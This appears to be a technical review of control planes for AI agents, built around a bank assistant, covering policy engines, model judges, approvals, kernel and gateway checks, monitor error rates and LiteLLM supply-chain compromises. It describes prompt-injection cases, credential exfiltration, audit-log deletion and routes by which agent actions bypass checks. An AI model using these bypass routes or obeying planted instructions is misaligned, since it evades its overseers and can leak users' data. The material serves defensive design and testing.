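Tallam tested the engine with 32 rules and delegation chains of up to 16 links. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and 99% took less than 20. The longest chain was slowest, but a one-link chain took 11 microseconds and a four-link chain took 4.9, so other factors affected the timings as much as length did.

The engine's decision time is only a small part of the delay. Tallam estimates that issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds, around a thousand times as long as the decision, and that a detailed check of data can take seconds. The tests simulated these steps.

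The tests also covered tampering with the audit records. Each record contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous record's hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone deletes a record from the middle, the next hash no longer matches. But deleting the last record leaves a shorter chain that still looks intact. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one record at random, checking the chain alone caught 88.2% of the deletions and missed only those of the last record.

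The 88.2% detection rate depends on the length of the test logs, because the chain alone cannot reveal deletion of the last record. A random deletion hits the last of *n* records with probability 1/*n*, so a miss rate of 11.8% implies logs of about eight or nine records. With 1,000 records, the chain would reveal 99.9% of random deletions. However, an intruder who had just sent the Orion file outside would want to delete the latest record. Adding a signed statement of the chain's latest hash exposed every deletion in the tests. If the bank published such a statement once a minute, an intruder could still remove records written since the last one.

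Tallam has not tested the system with a live agent, so there are no figures for how many attacks it would stop or how much legitimate work it would block. The reported replays covered two of the seven kinds of threat in the paper, along with an attempt to forge a delegation.

### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule always gives the same decision for the same facts, and the audit record can show which rule was applied. If the engine blocks the lawyer's email, an administrator can find the rule, rerun the decision and correct the mistake. Shlomov and colleagues argue that decisions left to a model's reasoning are hard to audit, and that a model's compliance with instructions is always probabilistic.

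Fixed rules, however, can't interpret prose. A rule can confirm that Dana is on the team, but it can't detect that "a third above Friday's close" reveals the bid or that the summary has the price wrong. A model judge, a language model that assesses a proposed action, can sometimes detect both problems. But it may give different answers to the same question, and text it reads can mislead it. Vague requests also cause mistakes, as they did for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

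A rule's decisions are also only as repeatable as the facts it receives. Tallam's engine evaluates the agent's plan, but many agents plan in ordinary language, so something has to turn that text into steps the rules can check. If a language model does this, it may misread the plan, and the engine would then apply its rules correctly to the wrong steps.

The two methods can work together if the judge is allowed to add restrictions but not remove them. Let 0 mean allow, 1 mean ask a person and 2 mean block:

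final decision = max(rule, judge)

| Proposed email | Rule | Judge | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary to Dana on the team | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Summary that includes another deal's price, to Dana on the team | 0 | 1 | Ask |
| Summary to an outside address, with a note claiming the client has agreed | 2 | 0 | Block |

In the third row, the note has led the judge to approve the email, but the rule still blocks it. A misled judge can therefore fail to raise an alarm, but it can't release anything the rules forbid. The drawback is that the judge also can't correct a rule that is too strict. The bank could let it suggest an exception for a person to approve.

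The judge will still raise some false alarms. If 1,000 emails a day pass the rules and the judge wrongly flags 2% of them, people have to review 20 harmless emails a day. If the judge can only send emails to a person for review, and never block them, each false alarm causes a short delay instead of a failed task. The audit record should include the judge's version, input and answer. An auditor who runs the judge again may get a different answer, but can still use the record to check that the engine handled the original answer correctly.

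CUGA, the IBM agent that Shlomov and colleagues describe, uses a similar mixture. Its Intent Guard may rely on a language model, but the later check that caught the reworded deletion request is a fixed scan of the agent's code for sensitive tools. The wording of a request doesn't affect that scan.

CUGA's policies improved its ordinary work with three different models, raising its success rate on 27 insurance tasks from 70–81% to 96–100%. Some of the policies give step-by-step instructions for the work, which helps to explain the gain.

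### When a person decides

Sending a hard case to a person helps only if that person examines it. Claude Code users approved nearly everything, but this doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests they saw may have been harmless. The paid testers' record is more worrying, because they rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Adding a second reviewer with the same rejection rate would not help much. Even if the two made their mistakes independently, both would approve about 75% (0.864²) of the dangerous commands.

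Tallam warns that people who get too many requests with too little context end up approving everything, but he has no data on reviewers and leaves the design of approvals as an open problem. He suggests keeping the share of actions sent to people within a target range. Meeting that target would not show whether reviewers read what they approve. The bank could check this by occasionally including test requests that reviewers should reject.

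Approval rules should depend on what an action does, since several tools can have the same effect. In Tallam's example, a company requires approval for email to outsiders, but an agent adds an outsider to a meeting and the calendar sends that person an invitation with the details. A rule covering every action that sends information outside the company would catch both. The rules can also depend on scale. For example, an agent might be free to cancel one meeting but need approval to cancel ten.

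The request should show the reviewer the facts on which the decision depends. For the lawyer's email, these would be:

- the full address and the lawyer's role on the deal;
- the summary itself, with its source and label;
- the rule that caused the request;
- whether the bank can reverse the action.

The harness should take these facts from the bank's records, because the assistant's explanation could be wrong or contain planted text. The approval should apply only to that address and that version of the summary. If either changes, the engine has to request approval again.

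The right reviewer depends on the question. The analyst can say which Dana she means, but she shouldn't approve an exception to a rule that protects the bank against leaks by its staff. Someone responsible for the deal should make that decision. If nobody answers in time, the email should not be sent.

### When the control plane stops working

If the policy engine is unavailable, the enforcement points can either let all traffic through (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). Anyone who can overload the engine can therefore switch off the checks in the first case and halt work in the second.

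Tallam's design fails closed, which is right for the Orion email but excessive for a request to rephrase a public announcement. The bank could instead set a default for each kind of action, holding anything that leaves the bank but letting staff continue low-risk work under the last known rules.

Incident reports from LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects applications to many models, show how easily a failure in a supporting system can cause an outage. In April 2026, brief database failures froze the gateway for 30 to 120 seconds at a time. The monitoring software classed the frozen gateway as dead and shut it down, which turned a short database problem into a full outage. In September, one customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory while a model provider was failing and a separate data store was unreachable. The customer's users received thousands of error messages.

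The harm from falling back on old data depends on the data. In January, a formatting error made LiteLLM's gateway use an old price list for about 20 minutes, which affected cost tracking for newer models but blocked no requests. In February, the gateway failed to refresh a list of permitted models. For about three hours, it rejected requests for a new Anthropic model from customers who had permission to use all of Anthropic's models. An old list can also admit people who have lost their access, as a nightly copy of the bank's permissions could.

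### When the control plane is compromised

A gateway may hold the passwords for every model and tool it connects to, along with logs of what people have asked. An intruder who takes over the policy engine could approve any action. Tallam calls this catastrophic, but points out that auditors can rerun fixed rules and find decisions that don't match. This works only if the intruder can't alter the audit records. It would not reveal stolen passwords, and it would reveal changes to the rules only if the auditors compared them with an approved version.

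Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, both times by publishing a malicious version of the software. *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, traces the March attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a compromised security tool. The malicious versions collected passwords and other credentials, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

Accounts differ on how long these versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, say about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better. PyPI estimates roughly 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only 68,000 installations across all versions.

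LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a new release system with isolated environments and stronger security checks. Despite that system, LiteLLM's release process built, signed and published another malicious version in October. The signature gave no protection because it confirmed only where the software had come from.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's investigation:

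1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a file containing a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter an experimental agent platform. The platform held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, with rights over all the company's code.
3. The attacker used those rights to obtain two engineers' tokens.
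4. LiteLLM had recently relaxed a rule that only an account tied to a particular device could approve a release. Any two engineers could now do so.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The platform had the same weakness as an assistant with an all-powerful service account. A narrower token would have limited the damage. The approval rule required two accounts, but one attacker controlled both, so approval no longer meant that two people had looked at the release.

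An early report, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), said that the attacker had taken the tokens from the gateway's logs. LiteLLM later warned that parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete, so the company's final analysis is more reliable. Logs can still leak credentials, though. In March, LiteLLM disclosed a separate fault in how it recorded the results of custom safety checks. The records could include users' passwords for model services in readable form, visible to administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system.

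The October version was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. According to The Vanguard USA, the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and found that the malware searched the gateway's database for stored model credentials. Storing those credentials centrally therefore made the theft more valuable. But the malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM, so an organisation could have lost other credentials without running a gateway.

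The bank can keep a single policy engine and still reduce this risk. The engine needs facts about the Orion email to make its decision, but it doesn't need the password for the mail server. A separate service can hold that password and issue a credential for one approved action at a time. The bank can also remove passwords from the audit records and store the records in a system that the engine's administrators can't change.

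New versions of the software need their own delay. PyPI recommends installing packages only after they have been public for a set period, such as three days, and using a lock file that accepts only known copies. Either measure, if already in place, would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period. A waiting period for Python packages doesn't cover ready-made container images, and the October attack also replaced several of these, including the one labelled "latest".

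## Where do the checks sit, and which actions do they miss?

A policy engine can decide only about actions that reach an enforcement point. Suppose the bank checks the assistant's emails at a gateway in front of the mail tool. If the assistant can also run code, it might write a program that connects directly to the mail server, bypassing the gateway. The bank's rules would not be applied to that email, and it would be missing from the gateway's audit record.

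### Six positions

The bank could check actions in six places. One is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files, starts programs and makes network connections for all other software.

| Position | What a check there can read | What passes it by |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of models or tools | The full text of requests and replies sent through it | Tools on the agent's own machine, and connections that code opens itself |
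| Harness | Each tool call, its arguments and the conversation | What a program does once the harness has started it |
| Library inside the application | The tool calls that developers have connected to it | Any tool they forgot to connect |
| Operating-system kernel | File names, programs started and network addresses | The meaning of a request, and work done entirely in memory |
| Provider's cloud service | Whatever the provider's own service handles | Actions outside that service |
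| Employee's browser or device | What staff type or paste, and which programs they run | Personal devices, and agents that run on servers |

agentgateway is an open-source example of the first position. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure*, it carries model requests, MCP tool calls, messages between agents and ordinary web traffic. If the Orion email goes through it, a rule can read both the address and the body. But a harness can also start an MCP server as a program on its own machine and exchange messages with it there. The gateway receives those messages only if the bank sets up the tool to use it.

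Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works mainly as a library. The launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), describes a policy engine that plugs into popular agent frameworks and intercepts each action before it runs. Microsoft claims the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a list from the security foundation OWASP, including attacks that hijack an agent's goal.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the Agent Governance Toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injections that corrupt an agent's reasoning, or leaks that result from a combination of permitted actions. It also warns that the engine allows every action if no policies are loaded, while a dashboard may still label the agent "governed". Strict mode avoids this by blocking any action that no rule allows. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* recommends strict mode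 because a rule written for one tool name won't match a tool registered under a different name.

Some providers build checks into their own services. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) give two Microsoft examples in *guardscope*. Foundry checks tool calls and their results inside its agent service, and Agent 365 applies policy to tool servers that an organisation has registered with it. Neither would cover an agent that the bank runs elsewhere with unregistered tools.

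Coverage can be incomplete even inside the provider's service. GitHub uses a firewall to limit its Copilot cloud agent's internet access, but the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the steps that prepare the agent's environment.

Checks on an employee's device can miss an agent running on it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that first ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The isolation confined the agent but also prevented companies' security software from inspecting what happened inside. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

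### Fifteen routes, eight designs

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 "action paths", the routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. They work out which of these routes each of eight designs would cover, from no check to a check in the kernel. An enforcement point "checks" a route if actions on that route have to pass through it. If a separate mechanism such as a network block stops the action, they count the route as "prevented". They count any other route as "bypassed", unless the outcome depends on how the organisation has set up the system.

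| Design | Routes checked | Routes prevented | Depends on set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, with local tools also sent through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the application | 5 | 0 | 1 |
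| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

The plain gateway checks only tool calls sent to it over the network. The kernel misses tools that work entirely in memory. Whether it covers jobs handed to a scheduler depends on where the organisation has installed its checks.

Five routes escape every design outside the kernel:

- operations on files or connections that a tool's own code performs inside the harness;
- requests to another program on the same machine, which may act on them or pass them on;
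- jobs that a scheduler runs later;
- programs that continue after the tool call has ended;
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

An agent may use one route thousands of times and another never, so 13 of the 15 routes may not account for 87% of actions. If the Orion assistant can't run code and all its tools are on the network, a plain gateway might check nearly all of the assistant's actions.

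Two entries also look too pessimistic. One concerns the first route in the list, which Toyoda and colleagues illustrate with Claude Code's tools for reading and changing files. But Anthropic says that Claude Code originally asked for approval before every write, so a harness can at least check the call that leads to the write. The other is the combination of harness and gateway. Two routes count as dependent on set-up under a plain gateway but as bypassed once harness permissions are added, although adding a second check should not make the first one worse.

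### Comparing a control's log with the kernel's

A control's own log can't reveal what the control never received. guardscope therefore compares the log with a separate record from the kernel:

1. The test software attempts an action that the policy must refuse. The test starts only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal.
2. The harness carries out 15 fixed actions.
3. The control logs its decisions, while a sensor called Tracee records what the kernel did.
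4. The software matches the two records and classifies each action. It accepts a refusal only if the kernel record shows no sign that the action happened.

Seven of the 15 actions (a separate set from the 15 routes) are tool calls. The other eight write files, start programs, open network connections or access credentials. Checks in the harness and inside the application covered all seven tool calls and none of the other eight. Adding a gateway to the harness gave the checks more information but didn't cover any more actions.

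Toyoda and colleagues tested the kernel position using ActPlane, a policy engine that runs inside the Linux kernel. It checked 7 of the 15 actions, almost exactly the ones the harness had missed. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because it had no hook for them. A hook is a point at which the kernel lets another program inspect or stop an operation. The 13 routes in the table are therefore what a kernel check could cover with enough hooks, not what ActPlane covered.

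Together, ActPlane and the harness checks would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. The remaining action was a direct network message, and blocking direct connections stopped both such messages in the tests that used that measure. A bank that used all three measures might therefore have checked or prevented every action in the test. But this conclusion combines results from separate runs, and Toyoda and colleagues did not test the three measures together.

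Most entries in the larger table rest on reasoning about the designs rather than tests, because the 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 routes. The software also replayed fixed actions without running a model. This makes the runs easy to compare, but it doesn't show how often a working agent would use an unchecked route.

The coverage score also doesn't measure whether a check made the right decision. A gateway with a rule that allowed every email would score the same as one with the bank's Orion rule. In the kernel run, ActPlane refused only one action, which is too little to show how well it enforces a policy. It also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so an organisation should test it on its own machines before relying on it.

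### Coverage against meaning

If the assistant sends the Orion summary, the kernel can record that a program opened the folder and then connected to the mail server. That record doesn't show whether the email was for Dana on the Orion team or Dana in facilities, because both emails would go to the same server. A check in the harness can read the recipient's address, but it may miss a script that sends the email another way.

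ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap by attaching labels to files, programs and connections. In the paper's example, a program that reads a file of passwords takes on the file's label, and a rule can then stop it from connecting to an outside server. The labels resemble those in FIDES, but they also follow data into scripts that FIDES can't observe. They don't distinguish between parts of a file or between emails sent through the same server.

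Many rules are out of the kernel's reach altogether. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules for coding agents from 64 software projects:

| What a check needs to enforce the rule | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| A single event, such as a command or connection | 29% |
| A record of earlier events | 16% |
| The contents of a file | 38% |
| An understanding of reasoning, communication or style | 17% |

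ActPlane can enforce the first two kinds, which make up 45% of the total. The share would probably be lower for a bank's rules about secrets and recipients, which depend more on what a message contains.

Checking actions in the kernel has the clearest advantage when an agent acts indirectly. Zheng and colleagues tested 114 recorded rule violations, and in two-thirds of them the forbidden step was inside a script or another file. ActPlane, which checks in the kernel, detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations, so the difference would be smaller for an agent that rarely runs scripts. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of 76 harmless cases, nearly always because a model had written the rule too broadly.

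Kernel checks can cause trouble for agents because the operating system normally blocks an action without giving a reason. When ActPlane explained which rule applied and how to comply, the agent corrected itself after 97.7% of detections, compared with 31.4% without the explanation. An organisation that adds kernel checks should therefore pass the reason for each refusal back to the harness.

In a second test, Zheng and colleagues gave agents 361 workplace tasks designed to tempt them into unsafe actions. Without protection, the agents acted unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. The 28 it missed involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside another service such as a database. ActPlane also reacted in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

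*AgentBouncer* (2026) tries to account for context when checking system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. It pauses each request before it takes effect. If a preset profile doesn't cover the request, a language model decides whether it is necessary and safe, given the task and the current tool call. AgentBouncer stores the decision for the rest of the task and can extend permission for one file to everything in the same folder. This saves time, but one mistaken permission could then cover files the model never checked.

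### Block the network by default

A network restriction doesn't have to interpret anything. If the bank lets the assistant connect only to a few approved services, a script that tries to contact any other server will fail, even if no other check has noticed it.

The operating system has to enforce restrictions on what an agent can do. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that a check inside the application covers only the tools that developers route through it, so one forgotten tool can bypass it. If the operating system forces all network traffic through a single gate, the agent's tools can't send emails, make payments or do anything else over the network without passing through it. The gate doesn't cover files or messages between programs on the same machine, which need their own restrictions.

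An exercise at Anthropic shows why a network block is useful even alongside a good classifier. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent stored credentials outside the company. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares an agent's actions with the user's request has little basis for flagging this step, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the transfer regardless of who asked for it.

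Blocking the network can also make an agent interrupt its user less often. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default and lets the agent write only inside its workspace. Within those limits the agent can mostly work without asking for permission, and Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts.

However, approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there. In one case reported to Anthropic, a planted instruction made Claude Cowork upload a user's files to an outsider's account at Anthropic. The list of approved addresses allowed the upload, as designed, because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to function. Anthropic added a proxy, a server that relays traffic, which accepts only requests with the credential issued for that session. The bank faces the same problem if it approves a file-sharing site, because the approval covers every account on the site, not just the bank's.

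Encryption limits what a proxy can check. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that its sandbox's proxy normally checks only the name of the requested site and does not read encrypted traffic. To inspect the contents, the bank would need a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts each message, and would have to configure the agent's machine to trust that proxy. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, so it is safer to remove the agent's ordinary network connection and make the proxy the only way out.

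### Keep credentials away from the agent

The proxy can also attach credentials to the agent's requests, as Thakker recommends. Anthropic uses this design for Claude in Slack, where each conversation thread runs in its own sandbox with no stored credentials. A proxy adds the credentials to outgoing requests, except those to GitHub, which follow a different procedure.

Credentials held by the gateway protect the bank on routes that no check covers. If the mail server accepts only such a credential, a script that reaches the server directly still can't send an email. The proxy still has to check each request against the permissions of the analyst and the assistant.

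The bank's policy engine may not manage credentials. Microsoft says its toolkit does not track which keys an agent is holding or withdraw them between tasks. If the Orion assistant receives a mail credential for one task and keeps it for the next, someone who hijacks the second task can use the credential.

### Combine positions and test them

For the Orion assistant, the harness is the best place to check Dana's address and the summary, because it has the full tool call. The bank can then block all network access except through the gateway, keep the mail credential at the gateway, and use a kernel sensor to look for activity that the harness didn't log. A second gateway would add less, since it would probably miss the same local actions as the first. The kernel sensor can flag an unexpected program even if it can't determine the program's purpose.

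The bank can test this arrangement in much the same way as guardscope. Its staff can have the assistant write a harmless file, start a harmless program and contact a test server, then look for each action in the logs. The first test should be an action the policy forbids. If the action succeeds, someone may have installed the policy engine without loading any rules. The bank should repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool or changes the harness, because either can create a new route.

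### Tools the bank doesn't know about

The controls around the bank's assistant do nothing if the analyst pastes the Orion summary into a public chatbot in her browser. They also miss an agent that she has installed on her laptop without approval. The bank probably already has several records that can help it find such tools:

- Network logs show which AI services the bank's devices contact, though encryption usually hides what staff send.
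- The identity provider can list outside applications that staff have allowed to use their work accounts.
- Device-management software lists installed programs and browser extensions.
- Expense claims may include subscriptions to AI services.

None of these records will show a chatbot used on a personal phone. Network logs may also miss an AI feature that a supplier adds to a product the bank already uses, because the traffic still goes to the same address. If the bank has approved a chatbot, the logs may not show whether the analyst is using her work account or a personal one. A check in the browser can tell the two accounts apart and block text copied from a restricted folder, but it has to monitor much more of what staff do. The bank usually needs only the name of the service to find out which tools people use.

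If the bank blocks a popular chatbot without offering a replacement, some staff may switch to their phones, where none of the bank's checks apply. The bank will often do better to approve an assistant that can do the same work and send its traffic through the gateway. It can then block the unapproved service on its own devices without giving staff a reason to get round the block.

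## How often are decisions wrong, and what does that cost?

Even a check that covers every route will make mistakes. Most will be false alarms, because nearly everyone who uses the bank's assistant is just doing their job.

### Ten hostile sessions in 100,000

Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 sessions a day and ten of them are hostile. A monitor that catches 90% of hostile sessions raises nine true alarms. The number of false alarms is the monitor's false positive rate multiplied by the other 99,990 sessions.

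| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true | Review time, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 0.05% | 50 | 9 | 15% | 10 hours |

At a 1% false positive rate, the bank would need 21 people to review alarms full-time. Catching all ten hostile sessions would add only one true alarm a day, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would remove about 950 false ones. With fewer false alarms, reviewers would be less likely to dismiss real ones out of habit.

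When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for Google's cyberattack probes, they weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Under that weighting, one missed attack in the bank's traffic would still be as bad as 1,000 false alarms, because one percentage point of false positives is about 1,000 sessions, while one point of missed attacks is a tenth of a session.

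Some kinds of work also trigger more false alarms than others. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless questions about security. If 1% of the bank's sessions were about security and the same rates applied, those 1,000 sessions would produce 141 false alarms and the other 99,000 would produce 297. The monitor would wrongly flag about one in seven of the security staff's sessions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found that filters on several platforms often misclassified harmless code review requests. The bank should therefore measure the false positive rate for each department as well as overall.

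### Why a detection rate means little alone

A true positive rate is the share of violations that a check catches. Help Net Security's *WitnessAI Agentic Control secures AI agents, tools, and MCP server access* reports a rate of 99.3% for WitnessAI's platform, but no false positive rate. A program that flagged every message would score 100%. At 99.3%, the platform would catch nearly all of the bank's ten hostile sessions, but without a false positive rate, the bank can't tell whether it would raise 50 false alarms a day or 5,000. The figure comes from the vendor and describes guardrails for employees, not the agent controls that the article announces.

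*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports how often several ways of checking an agent's proposed actions miss dangerous actions and flag harmless ones, based on 300 scenarios that Yang wrote. Here a dangerous action counts as missed if the check allowed it, with or without a warning, and a harmless one counts as flagged if the check did anything except allow it.

| Check | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Median delay |
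|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 88.4% | 0% | 0.05 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, with DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 96.2% | 3,558 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1,345 ms |
| AgentTrust's fixed rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.72 ms |
| Fixed rules, then the judge | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |

NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit designed mainly for chatbots, caught every dangerous action in this configuration, but it would also stop almost all work. A vendor could still truthfully advertise a 100% detection rate.

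Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic, which makes false alarms look rare. Yang's second set had 344 dangerous actions and 188 harmless ones. The fixed rules caught about 322 of the dangerous actions and raised four false alarms. With the same error rates in the bank's traffic, they would raise about 2,100 false alarms and nine true ones.

Combined scores can hide the same problem. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on jailbreaks from sources left out of their training data. A small neural network called Mamba had an F1 score of 98.1 out of 100. But 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so flagging everything would have scored 98.5. The published figures imply that Mamba wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts.

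### Errors that add up over a long task

An agent can trigger a false alarm at every step. If each of 100 steps has a 0.5% chance of a wrongful stop, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If errors were independent, about 39% of tasks would be interrupted. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because work that resembles an attack at one step will probably resemble one at later steps too. A thousand of these tasks would contain about 500 wrongful stops. If the stops came in groups of five, they would affect only 100 tasks, but those tasks would be very hard to finish.

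About a third of tasks with 100 checked actions would have at least one false alarm at Anthropic's 0.4% false positive rate for auto mode. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. But when Claude Code runs without a user interface, it can't prompt the user after three blocks in a row, so it ends the process. A few false alarms could therefore end an overnight job.

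The risk of missing a violation also grows with repeated attempts. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the real actions that exceeded a user's request. If an agent tried five such actions and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%. Stopping the agent after three blocks in a row would reduce this to 43%. The limit therefore helps most against an agent that keeps trying other ways to do what was blocked.

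### Delay and running cost

Majhi and colleagues measured the delay of several classifiers that screen prompts for jailbreaks, and estimated the cost of running them from server rental prices. Larger models usually need a graphics processor (GPU), which costs more to rent.

| Classifier | Processor | Delay per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier using word frequencies | Ordinary | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
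| LightGBM, a set of decision trees | Ordinary | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

The estimates assume the servers are never idle, and Majhi and colleagues timed the classifiers on more powerful machines than the ones they priced, so real costs could be higher. Even so, a bank that ran a million checks a day would save only about $13 a day by choosing the cheapest classifier instead of the most expensive. It would lose that saving if the cheapest classifier raised a few more false alarms for people to review.

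All four models did about equally well on familiar kinds of attack, but LightGBM caught only 26% of the attacks from new sources, while Gemma caught 66.5%. LightGBM's poor detection also weakened a cascade in which it passed only uncertain cases to Mamba, the better model. It confidently classed 72% of the new attacks as harmless, so they never reached Mamba. A cascade saves money only on traffic that its first model can classify accurately, and a high confidence score is not evidence of that accuracy.

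Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the assistant's own to monitor every exchange could double the cost of running the assistant. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model judge, and a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything.

Delay matters more for agents than for chat because each action may have to wait. Over 100 actions, Yang's fixed rules would add about 0.2 seconds and the DeepSeek judge more than two minutes. On the second test set, the rules and judge combined had a median delay of only 8.6 milliseconds, because over half the actions were dangerous and the rules blocked about half of all actions before they reached the judge. In ordinary work, nearly every action would go to the judge, which took about 1.6 seconds on average.

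In a small trial, Yang consulted the judge only when the rules returned a warning or asked for review. Compared with consulting the judge every time, this kept about 80% of the reduction in missed attacks and added only about 30% as many false alarms. For the bank, it would also avoid delaying most harmless actions.

### What has to wait

The bank can avoid some of this delay by running checks at the same time as other work. If a check on the analyst's message takes 1.3 seconds and the model takes four seconds to write a summary, starting both together means the check adds no delay to the summary. The harness still has to hold back the summary and any tool calls until the check has finished. Several checks on one action can also run together, so the action waits only for the slowest.

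Other checks have to finish before the next step. Permission checks on documents and filters on tool results must finish before the model reads the text, and checks on an email must finish before the harness sends it.

The bank can review the whole session after it ends if it can undo whatever the agent did. Auto mode skips its classifier for edits to project files because developers can inspect and reverse them later. When one agent delegates work to another, auto mode checks the request and can refuse it. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, but this check only adds a warning. By then, any harmful action that the other checks missed has already happened.

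### How to test a control plane

The false positive rate is the easier error rate to measure. Because hostile sessions are rare, it nearly equals the share of all sessions that the monitor flags. In the first row of the alarm table, the monitor flags 1,009 of 100,000 sessions, or 1.009%, and its false positive rate is 1%. The bank can therefore estimate the rate by running a new monitor for a day without acting on its verdicts and counting the flags.

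The bank needs test attacks to measure how many attacks the monitor misses, because it doesn't know which real sessions are hostile. Rechecking a random 1% of the sessions the monitor cleared would be a poor substitute. Even if the monitor missed all ten hostile sessions each day, the sample would include one only about every ten days. The bank also needs many test attacks. If a monitor catches 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for that kind of attack could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%.

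NVIDIA recommends testing a guardrail on a curated set of interactions with known expected behaviour, and calculating the share that fully comply with policy. This is a useful regression test, but a single score can mislead. If 95% of the interactions are harmless, a control plane that allows everything scores 95%. The bank should report the share of violations stopped separately from the share of harmless tasks completed, and compare both with results when the control plane is off. Otherwise it could mistake a system that blocks most work for a secure one, which is the risk in reading Progent's low attack rates on AgentDyn alone.

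The harmless tasks should come from the bank's own traffic, since thresholds chosen on other traffic often fail. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built its test set from simulated attacks and anonymised records of its own agents. The records contained unusual cases that the simulated attacks did not cover. A public benchmark would be even less likely to include a lawyer who legitimately receives deal terms from outside the bank.

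Some testers should also study the defence and change their attacks in response. After Apollo Research shared successful attacks on auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. According to Anthropic, it caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is better evidence than Yang's second test, because Yang added rules for some missed cases and then kept those cases in the test.

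But testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks, even one the developer hasn't seen, only partly substitutes for testing it against a person who keeps trying. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### What organisations report from live use

OpenAI has published two accounts of monitoring its own coding agents. The first describes a monitor that reviewed an agent's work within 30 minutes of completion, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, which also reports that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, about 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none raised the most severe kind. That is about seven alerts a day, or at most one in 10,000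 sessions, so people could plausibly review them all. The alert count does not show how much the monitor missed.

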